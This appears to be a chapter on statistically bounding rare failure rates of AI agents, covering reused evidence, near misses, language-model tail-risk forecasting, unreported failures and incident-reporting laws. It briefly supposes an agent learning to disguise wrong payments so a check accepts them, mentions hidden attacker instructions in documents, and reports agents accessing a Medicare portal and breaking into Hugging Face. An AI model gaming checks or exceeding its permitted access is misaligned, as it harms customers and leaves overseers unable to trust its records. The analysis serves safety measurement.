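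This happens because the beliefs leave a 5% chance that the new version is worse. In the worst case, that whole 5% falls on the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit. An almost perfect old version would produce a very long clean record, so seeing such a record makes this possibility more likely. None of the stated beliefs rules it out, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes it. The assessor has to find evidence for a belief that does rule it out, for example that an update to a very good version rarely produces a bad one. The effect is weaker when the limit is further from the engineering goal. In their example of a driverless car moving to a new city, the limit is 100 times the goal, and evidence from the old city can reduce the miles needed in the new one to zero before the requirement starts to rise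 again.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that stays the same while the season changes. Bad conditions make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so they set their confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter at 90%. They are also 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and they want to claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, their confidence in that claim is 84.4%, and adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios, and that the gains level off as the record grows.

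These percentages seem too high for a worst case. The same beliefs allow a prior with four possibilities:

- 70% that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons
- 10% that it is perfect in winter and just misses the summer limit
- 10% that its rate is just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons
- 10% that it always fails in winter and fails once in 10,000 scenarios in summer

With this prior, confidence after the same record is only 84.7%. The last possibility is absurd, but it fits the stated beliefs until the winter record rules it out. Under this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios still replace about 160 summer ones, so the estimate of 120 is of the right order. But the gain peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios and disappears by about 5,600 instead of levelling off. Salako and colleagues' results would suggest this pattern.

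All of these results depend on the confidence that the new system is no worse, which cannot be derived mathematically. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes made things worse. Adding an independent safety monitor justifies more confidence than fixing a bug, because a monitor can normally only reduce the number of dangerous failures, while a fix sometimes creates a new bug. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% confidence as a cautious figure when no better evidence is available.

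### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

A good record can lose its relevance even if the software does not change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4, which measured the rocket's position and movement. Littlewood and colleagues cite this reuse as a case in which people wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did. A number derived from that speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the program shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The failed calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it because it worked on Ariane 4.

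The successful Ariane 4 flights were evidence about the software only at lower speeds. A thousand more would have added no evidence about its reliability on Ariane 5, because the input that caused the failure there could not occur on Ariane 4.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, took some of its software from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which also had hardware interlocks to prevent overdoses. The manufacturer left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but there it only blew fuses. The manufacturer's safety analysis had excluded software errors, partly on the grounds that the software had been tested in the field on earlier machines.

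This fault appeared only if an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. New operators were usually slower than that, so the danger grew as they became more skilled. After an early accident, the manufacturer changed how the machine checked the position of its turntable and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. No one had proved that the turntable caused the accident, and more overdoses followed.

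### Deciding whether a change is small enough

If only the mix of tasks has changed, a simple calculation shows how much of the old evidence survives. As before, write P(x) for the old share of tasks of type x and f(x) for the probability that such a task fails. If P′(x) is the new share and r is the largest value of P′(x)/P(x) for any type, then

new failure rate = Σ P′(x) · f(x) ≤ r · old failure rate

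Suppose the agent has completed 1,000,000 tasks without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million, and payments then grow from 1% of tasks to 3%. No other type of task grows by a larger factor, so r is 3 and the new bound is 9 per million, just within the limit. If payments grow to 4%, the bound is 12 per million, which exceeds the limit, so the old record is no longer enough. If customers send a type of task that never occurred before, r is infinite, as it was for Ariane 5. Bishop and Povyakalo treat the related problem of a test whose mix of demands differs from actual use in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

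The types have to be narrow enough that f(x) stays the same, so payments through a new bank may need their own type. The safeguards, including any human approval of payments, also have to stay the same.

If the software has changed, the developer can ask how many tasks the change could spoil:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ

Here δ is the share of tasks that the old version would have handled safely and the new one gets seriously wrong. The design of a small code fix may limit δ. If the changed code runs in only 1 in 200,000 tasks, δ is at most 5 per million. The agent with 1,000,000 clean tasks then has a new bound of 8 per million, and the developer can keep the old record.

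The developer has no such argument for a retrained model and has to measure δ, for example by replaying recorded tasks through both versions in a realistic copy of the customers' systems. Even if the old version never failed, showing that δ is below 10 per million takes 300,000 replayed tasks without a new failure, as many as testing the new version from scratch. The old record can still reduce checking, because reviewers can skip every task on which both versions took exactly the same actions. For retrained models it therefore seems best to use the old record as a source of test cases and start a new count of failures.

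A developer with a long history of updates could use that history instead, but only if it knows whether each update raised the failure rate. If none of 60 similar updates had, the rule of three would support about 95% confidence that the next one won't either. An agent at half its limit averages about 1.2 serious failures between weekly updates, or about 2.3 if its rate doubles. The developer can't reliably distinguish these rates from one week's count, so it would need to track something that happens more often than serious failures.

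## Near misses as evidence about accidents that have not happened

Near misses usually happen more often than serious failures. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes them as harmless events that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances. They are one kind of precursor, an event that could have led to an accident but did not. The example agent would have a near miss if, for instance, it tried to pay the wrong account and an automatic check stopped the payment.

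If the count of precursors also includes the events of the same kind that did end in an accident, then

accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor becomes an accident

### What forty near misses add

Suppose the agent completes 1,000,000 tasks with 40 near misses and no accident. The 95% upper bound on the precursor rate is 52 per million tasks. None of the 40 became an accident, so the 95% upper bound on the probability that a precursor becomes an accident is 7.2%. The product is 3.8 accidents per million tasks, which is higher than the 3.0 that the rule of three gives without the near misses. Because either bound could be wrong, the product isn't guaranteed to be a 95% bound. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of error provides that guarantee but raises the product to 4.8.

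The near misses don't help here because the only evidence that they rarely become accidents is the lack of accidents in the same million tasks. To tighten the bound, the operator needs separate evidence of how often they do. For example, the developer could plant 2,000 wrong payments in a copy of the system. If the check stops them all, it misses at most 1 in 540 at 97.5% confidence. With a precursor rate of at most 54 per million, also at 97.5%, the bound on wrong payments falls to 0.10 per million, 30 times lower than the direct bound. The new bound is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the agent's own.

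An operator who knows nothing about the second factor can assume that it is 1, which treats every near miss as an accident. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions. The example limits how often an emergency braking system may brake without cause to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, although most unnecessary braking would not end in a collision. The agent had 40 near misses in the month, which is too many for this approach. With four or fewer, its limit of 10 per million would hold even if every near miss had been an accident.

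Near misses are also useful for detecting changes in the accident rate. If the share of precursors that become accidents stays the same, the accident rate doubles whenever the near-miss rate does. An e-value alarm that bets on a doubling from 40 near misses a month would detect that doubling in about six days. If 1 precursor in 100 becomes an accident, an alarm that counts only accidents would take about 19 months.

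### How the nuclear industry scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the second factor separately for each event, using a risk model of the plant where it happened. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two kinds of score. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that this event and any equipment failures that followed would lead to core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

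A broken component counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. For disturbances, the threshold can be higher and differs between plants. A precursor is "important" if its score is at least 1 in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the results for a typical year. Plants filed 165 event reports, analysts examined 24 in detail, and nine were precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and was a precursor. Because the threshold differs between plants, the number of precursors is a rough measure of risk.

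The scores are more informative than the count. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter found no significant trend and took this as a sign that plants manage their risks effectively. That inference seems too confident because it depends so much on two events. Two events in ten years are consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per decade.

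The agent's developer could score near misses in the same way. Suppose 38 of the 40 had several other safeguards behind them, so each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident. The other two did no harm only because a customer happened to notice, and each had a 1 in 3 chance. The expected number of accidents is then 0.67 a month, nearly all of it from those two near misses.

Adding up such scores to estimate an accident rate can count the same risk twice. Suppose core damage requires a loss of outside power while the emergency generator is broken. The power fails once in 20 years, and the generator is broken 1% of the time, so the true rate is 0.0005 a year. Each power failure with a working generator scores 1%, which adds 0.0005 a year on average. The periods with a broken generator and no power failure add another 0.0005, so the total is twice the true rate. The double counting matters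 less for trends, because the error is similar every year.

*The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several methods statisticians have proposed for estimating accident rates from precursors. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) presents a more recent method, which combines precursor data with a prior whose own parameters are uncertain, and uses the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident as an example.

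### From close calls in traffic to collisions

Traffic researchers rarely have a risk model for each near miss, but they can measure how close it was. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Researchers can then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to extrapolate from the closest encounters to actual collisions.

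The researcher chooses a threshold of u seconds and keeps only the conflicts with a shorter time to collision. If y is the number of seconds by which a conflict passes the threshold, the theory says that for a strict enough threshold, y approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. A collision means a time to collision of zero, so y must reach u. The probability that a conflict past the threshold ends in a collision is

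R = (1 + ξ·u/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the distribution and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends σ/|ξ| seconds past the threshold. If that endpoint comes before contact, the predicted number of crashes is zero. The expected number of crashes is R times the number of conflicts past the threshold.

The result depends heavily on ξ. The table uses a threshold of 1.4 seconds and a scale of 0.40 seconds.

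| Shape ξ | Probability that a conflict past the threshold becomes a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 |
| 0 | 1 in 33 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 74 |
| −0.2 | 1 in 410 |
| −0.28 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| −0.29 | 0 |

These threshold and scale values, with a shape of −0.28, come from one of five junctions in Leeds that Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) studied in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, using a driving model trained on real traffic, and compared the predictions with three years of police records. At another junction, the fitted shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five repeats.

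When Liu and colleagues fitted each repeat separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the repeats before fitting, only three did. At one junction, where the real rate was 1 crash a year, pooling reduced the prediction from 1.79 to 0.01.

This is weak support for the method. The junctions had between one and eight crashes each in three years, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 crashes compared with the model's 0.61. The published formula also multiplies R only by the number of observation periods in a year. It seems to leave out the number of conflicts past the threshold, and including that number would change the predictions.

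The simulated crashes were a much worse guide to the real crash rate. At one junction they implied 47,304 crashes a year, while the real number was fewer than three. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the driving model had learned from many near misses but very few crashes.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold by taking the closest encounter in each short block of time. It reports scores of 0.75 to 0.89 on a test of how well a model ranks riskier moments above safer ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a model can rank them perfectly while predicting ten times too many crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) concludes that no near-miss measure is valid for every kind of conflict. The ordinary time to collision, for instance, suits cars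 that follow one another better than cars whose paths cross.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A tester can give a language model the same prompt thousands of times and measure how often it fails, which is impossible with a near miss on the road. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method works as follows:

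1. Take a sample of prompts from the same population as those the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
5. Extend the line to predict the highest score among many more prompts.

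On this line, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 2 in a billion chance of a harmful answer (−ln p = 20), and the riskiest of 1,000 has an 8 in 10 million chance (−ln p = 14). The factor is then 0.7, so −ln p for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should be about 6.9, a chance of 1 in 1,000.

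Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

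Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They also all kept the kind of prompts fixed, whereas the agent's customers change what they send and attackers adapt.

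Measuring p by repetition takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by sampling from a version of the model deliberately made less safe. They then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also show that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

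The forecasts can fail badly when the test sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that complies with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One of the worse forecasts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the number of prompts grew only about eightfold.

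Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and 60. However, a developer would have to check that this also holds for kinds of prompts that were missing from the training.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure the second factor of the decomposition in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, search near them for others at least as severe, and repeat. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the last set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 trials to find very long, wasteful answers and estimate how probable such answers are. But their prompts come from a random generator,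 and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### The dispute over accident ratios

Many workplaces use a much simpler rule, a fixed ratio of near misses to serious injuries. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Frank Bird published a similar ratio in 1969, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury.

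The triangle combines the claim that the ratio of small to large accidents is fixed with the claim that both have the same causes, so that preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones. The second claim can be true without the first. Whether a dropped hammer kills someone depends on who is standing below, so fewer dropped hammers should mean fewer deaths, whatever the ratio on a particular building site.

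Common events are poor evidence about serious accidents when the two have different causes. In 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, although preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent overfilling.

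The same is true of the agent's 40 scored near misses. If the developer eliminates the 38 that had further safeguards behind them, the count falls by 95% but the expected number of accidents falls by less than 1%. It therefore seems reasonable to use a ratio only within one type of event, and only after checking that the same mechanism causes the near misses and the accidents.

### Targets and accidents without warning

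A valid precursor can stop predicting accidents once someone tries to reduce it. Suppose the developer retrains the agent with a penalty each time the check stops a payment. The agent may become more careful, or it may learn to fill in wrong payments so that the check accepts them. If near misses fall from 40 to 4 a month but the chance that a wrong payment gets through rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the expected number of accidents rises fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2 a month.

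Staff can also lower the count by not reporting near misses. The developer should therefore keep at least one precursor measure out of both training and bonuses, and repeat the test with planted errors after every update. Schwarzer and Niekum take a similar precaution in training. They allow a prompt's score to change only in the safer direction, so that the model has less opportunity to become predictable by becoming worse.

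Some accidents have no precursor that anyone records. The program that mishandled 29 February ran normally until the day it failed. A nuclear risk model can't score a path to core damage that it leaves out. Anis and colleagues note that most near-miss studies of traffic consider only conflicts between vehicles, although collisions with kerbs and barriers make up a large share of severe crashes in which a car leaves the road.

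For the agent, the test with planted payments lowers the bound on wrong payments to 0.10 per million tasks. It provides no information about deleted records if nothing ever interrupts a deletion. The operator's only evidence about deletions is then still the million tasks without an accident, so the bound on all serious failures together stays at about 3 per million.

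## Failures that are missed, unreported or found late

The agent's bound of 3 accidents per million tasks assumes that somebody notices and records every accident. Let a be the ascertainment probability, the chance that the operator detects, recognises and records a failure that occurs. If the agent fails with probability p per task, failures enter the record with probability a·p per task. A clean record over n tasks therefore bounds only the product of the two:

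a · p ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(a · n)

If a is 30%, no recorded failures in 1,000,000 tasks gives a bound of 10 per million, which equals the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. If a is 10%, the bound is three times the limit.

If the operator can't justify a lower limit above zero for a, they have no useful upper bound on p. An agent that failed on half its tasks would also have a clean record if nobody noticed its failures. More data do not help, because ten more years without a recorded failure would lower only the bound on the product of a and p.

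Unrecorded failures also invalidate the e-value test that supports the claim. Suppose the agent's true failure rate equals the limit, but only 30% of its failures are recorded. If the test bets on a failure rate of a tenth of the limit, its capital grows on average and is almost certain to reach 20 eventually. To restore the 5% guarantee, the operator can test the recorded failure rate against 30% of the limit, which raises the number of clean tasks required from 333,000 to 1.1 million.

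Missing failures can't cause a false alarm, so the alarm test keeps its guarantee, but they can prevent a real alarm. If an agent fails at five times its limit and only 30% of failures are recorded, its recorded failure rate is 1.5 times the limit. An alarm that bets on three times the limit then tends to lose capital and will probably never go off.

### How a failure drops out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. An example of an incident would be the example agent deleting a customer's archived contracts.

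1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. Slow and diffuse harms often disappear here, such as a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes. The deleted contracts disappear here too if nobody opens the archive.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that an AI system was responsible. The customer may blame an employee or a faulty disk. Failures that resemble ordinary human mistakes are easy to lose at this stage.
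3. **Recording.** Somebody has to create a record and keep it. If the agent's logs expire after 30 days, nobody can trace a deletion that comes to light after 60.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who reports it. A private settlement can end the story here, as can secrecy on grounds of national security.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if the failure happened far from English-language media.
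6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

If 80% of failures pass each stage, 26% reach the database. The operator's log depends on only the first three stages, but at the same rate it contains only 51% of failures.

Recording is a particular problem for agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and give investigators access to them. Without those logs, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent misread a request or followed instructions an attacker had hidden in a document.

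### What the public databases count

Two of the best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. Both are biased towards sudden, dramatic harm to people whom English-language journalists write about. The volunteer database also depends on a small group, since 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

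Companies add little to these records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that after the AI Incident Database began to collect official responses, 5.8% of new incidents had one. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings to US investors. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

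The databases can also count the same failure more than once. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so later articles about an incident may create new entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

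Trends in these counts are hard to interpret because the counts depend on use and reporting as well as the failure rate. In the AI Incident Database, matches for the same kind of harm rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of chatbot conversations in which US users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million, while the number of these in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

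That fall is uncertain, as the model used by Mengesha and colleagues gives only a 59% probability that both it and the rise in use occurred. The percentages from OpenAI's tests are probably too high, because the tests used deliberately challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel out. This seems right, but reporting has to be stable too, and lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have probably made journalists look harder for such cases.

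### Crash reports with missing details, missing crashes and new thresholds

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

A company can report a crash on time and still leave out the most important part. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a driverless-car company, describes a crash on 2 October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October did not mention the dragging. The first to include it was dated 3 November, 32 days after the crash. Cruise had given NHTSA a video of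 the whole event on 3 October, but until the November report, anyone who relied on the written reports would have known about the collision but not the dragging, which was the car's worst error.

Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and added details to four other crash reports. It also had to report how many miles its cars drove in each postal area, which the Standing General Order does not require.

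According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's crash counts were incomplete because the company receives data from a car only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla also receives data mainly for crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021, so a company that relied on airbag deployment could miss about four in five. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which the cars had sent Tesla no data. Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for missing crashes, because people leave many minor crashes unreported.

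Better data can also make a manufacturer look less safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a company with advanced data links to its vehicles may report more crashes than one that relies on customer reports.

Some of Tesla's reports also arrived late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists an investigation into numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. Companies generally had one or five days to report a crash after receiving notice of it. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

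Even complete reports may not be comparable over time, because NHTSA has changed which crashes count. In 2021, as FleetOwner reported, companies had 24 hours to report crashes that led to a death, hospital treatment, a tow-away or an airbag deployment, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report every other driverless crash with injury or property damage monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the rules in force since June 2025:

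- Companies have five days to report serious crashes.
- A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable.
- A minor driverless crash counts only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something.

A company's count of reported crashes could therefore have fallen in 2025 without any change in its cars. An analyst can partly correct for this by applying the new thresholds to the old reports. Companies with no crashes also no longer have to file monthly reports, which is harder to correct for. If a company submits nothing, an analyst can't tell whether it had no crashes that month or failed to report them.

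### AI agents whose developers found out late

Several cases from 2026 show similar delays for AI agents. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. Until then, any failure count based on what OpenAI knew would have omitted the incident.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 17 July, nobody had yet attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, so an operator in OpenAI's position that checked only its own failure log would have found no record of it.

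Google confirmed in September that breaches had occurred in a test in May. It took at most about four months to notice them, and may have known well before it confirmed them publicly.

### Estimating how many failures are missing

An operator can measure part of the ascertainment probability by planting failures. Suppose the example agent's developer secretly plants 200 wrong payments and deleted records in test accounts, and the usual monitors and staff record 190 of them. At 97.5% confidence, the monitors and staff record at least 91% of such failures. The million clean tasks give a bound of 3.7 per million on recorded failures, also at 97.5% confidence. Dividing by 0.91 gives a bound of 4.1 per million on all failures, at 95% confidence. If the monitors and staff record only 60, the bound rises to about 16 per million, which is too high to support the claim.

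Planted failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones. They also have to pass through the same stages, because a test of the developer's own monitors doesn't measure whether customers complain. If the operator records 90% of wrong payments but only 10% of deletions, the 50% average is misleading because most real failures could be deletions. Without evidence about the mix of real failures, the operator has to use the lowest figure, 10%.

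Random audits don't depend on failures being reported, because auditors check the chosen tasks whether or not anyone has complained. However, if the agent's rate of serious failures is at its limit, auditing 100,000 tasks finds only one on average, too few to estimate the ascertainment probability. The 300,000 clean audits calculated earlier can support the claim without the ordinary record, but only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise 80%, 375,000 clean audits are needed.

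Reporting delays need another correction. Let F(d) be the share of failures that reach the record within d days. A task that is d days old counts as F(d) of a task. Suppose the agent's reporting delays average 30 days, with F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/30). At the end of its first month, the million tasks count as about 370,000, and if no failures have been reported, the bound is 8.1 per million. If there are still no reported failures from those tasks 30 days later, they count as about 770,000 and the bound falls to 3.9 per million.

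This method keeps recent tasks in the calculation, but it assumes that every failure is eventually reported and that delays follow the same pattern as before. Neither assumption is safe for a new system. A two-month record contains no three-month delays, so an operator who fits F to it will think reports arrive faster than they do. In Tesla's case, a model based on prompt reports would have treated the missing crashes as if they had never happened.

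### Comparing two sources of reports

If an operator has two separate ways of finding failures, capture-recapture can estimate how many both have missed. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. Suppose that over three months the agent's automatic monitor catches 12 serious failures and customers report 10, with 4 in common. The monitor caught 4 of the customers' 10, so it seems to catch 40% of failures. Its 12 catches then imply a total of 12/0.4, or

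N = 12 · 10/4 = 30

The estimated total of 30 failures in 3 million tasks is 10 per million, exactly at the limit. The 18 different failures the operator has recorded would give only 6 per million. With so few failures, chance affects the estimate a lot. An overlap of 3 would have given an estimate of 40 failures, and an overlap of 5 would have given 24.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not a customer reports it. But both sources often find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose there were really 60 failures, 20 obvious and 40 subtle. The monitor catches 50% of the obvious ones and customers report 40% of them, while each source finds only 5% of the subtle ones. On average this gives 12 catches, 10 reports and about 4 failures in common, the same counts as before. Positive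 dependence therefore makes the estimate of total failures too low, so the system looks safer than it is.

Negative dependence between customer reports and monitor flags makes the estimate of total failures too high. If customers don't bother to report failures that the monitor has already flagged, fewer failures appear in both records, and the same counts could come from only 20 failures.

An audit of randomly chosen tasks is the best second source, because the two sources are independent if the auditors recognise every failure in those tasks. But capture-recapture works by comparing recorded failures, so it cannot correct a record that contains no failures.

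### What the law requires companies to report

A regulator could reduce the need for such estimates by requiring reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents specifically.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
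| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

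The postponement comes from an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Providers of general-purpose models can also follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for them to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the code nor the Act specifies how to analyse the data.

Most of the example agent's failures would probably fall outside these laws. A payment to the wrong account is serious for the customer but far from catastrophic. Reporting deadlines also generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to shorten delays like OpenAI's two months in the Medicare case.

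The laws also don't give outsiders enough data to calculate a failure rate, because they don't require companies to publish incident reports alongside the number of tasks their systems handled. Ten incidents could mean a rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks or 1 in 100 million. The laws focus on harm that has occurred, so most near misses go unrecorded. NHTSA's crash data has the same two gaps. NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, but in 2026 it refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

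Insurers could help fill both gaps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation, in which pilots report near misses. It also suggests that insurers work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI, which would supply the missing denominator.

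### When more reports mean better detection

Penalties can increase or reduce reporting, depending on what they punish. Cruise paid a penalty for leaving information out, which gives other companies a reason to report fully. If a company loses a contract each time it reports a failure, it has a reason to look less carefully for failures or to describe them as customer errors. Anonymous reporting weakens that incentive, but investigators may then be unable to follow up.

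Publicity can change both how often failures happen and how often they are reported. After a well-known incident, customers check their records and find old failures they had missed. Companies may also become more careful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

The recorded count can therefore rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose the example agent averages ten serious failures a month and its operator records three of them. The operator then adds a button for reporting mistakes and improves the agent. Serious failures fall by a quarter, to an average of 7.5 a month, but the operator now records 60% of them, so the recorded count rises by half, to 4.5.

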